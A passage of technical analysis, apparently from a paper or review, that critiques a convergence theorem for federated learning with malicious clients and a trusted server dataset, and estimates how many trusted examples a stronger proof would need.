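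The good fraction alpha appears only in the first term, so a smaller alpha means more rounds but no loss of final accuracy. In the general theorem, by contrast, the bound grows like 1/√alpha. However, the server could also ignore the clients and minimize the trusted loss itself. At that minimum, the population gradient is nonzero only because the server's data is not quite typical and the sample is finite. If zeta(N) bounds the squared sampling error, the same assumptions limit the squared gradient there to 2.4·(delta₁ + zeta(N)), which is below the sum of the theorem's last two terms. The theorem therefore shows that malicious clients do no lasting harm, but it does not show that using honest clients gives a better result than training on the trusted data alone.

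The sketch by Kritharakis and colleagues has the same weakness, since a model that minimizes the trusted loss is already within 2·delta of the best possible. It also assumes that the trusted loss is accurate at every parameter, which normally takes more examples for larger networks. Accuracy at the models the server could reach by its choices would be enough. With ten clients and 50 rounds, about 5,900 trusted examples give an accuracy of a tenth of the loss's range if the server keeps one model per round, and about 17,500 do if it may average any group of models. Neither number depends on the size of the network, so a proof along these lines could show a benefit from the honest clients when the trusted set is too small to train the network on its own.
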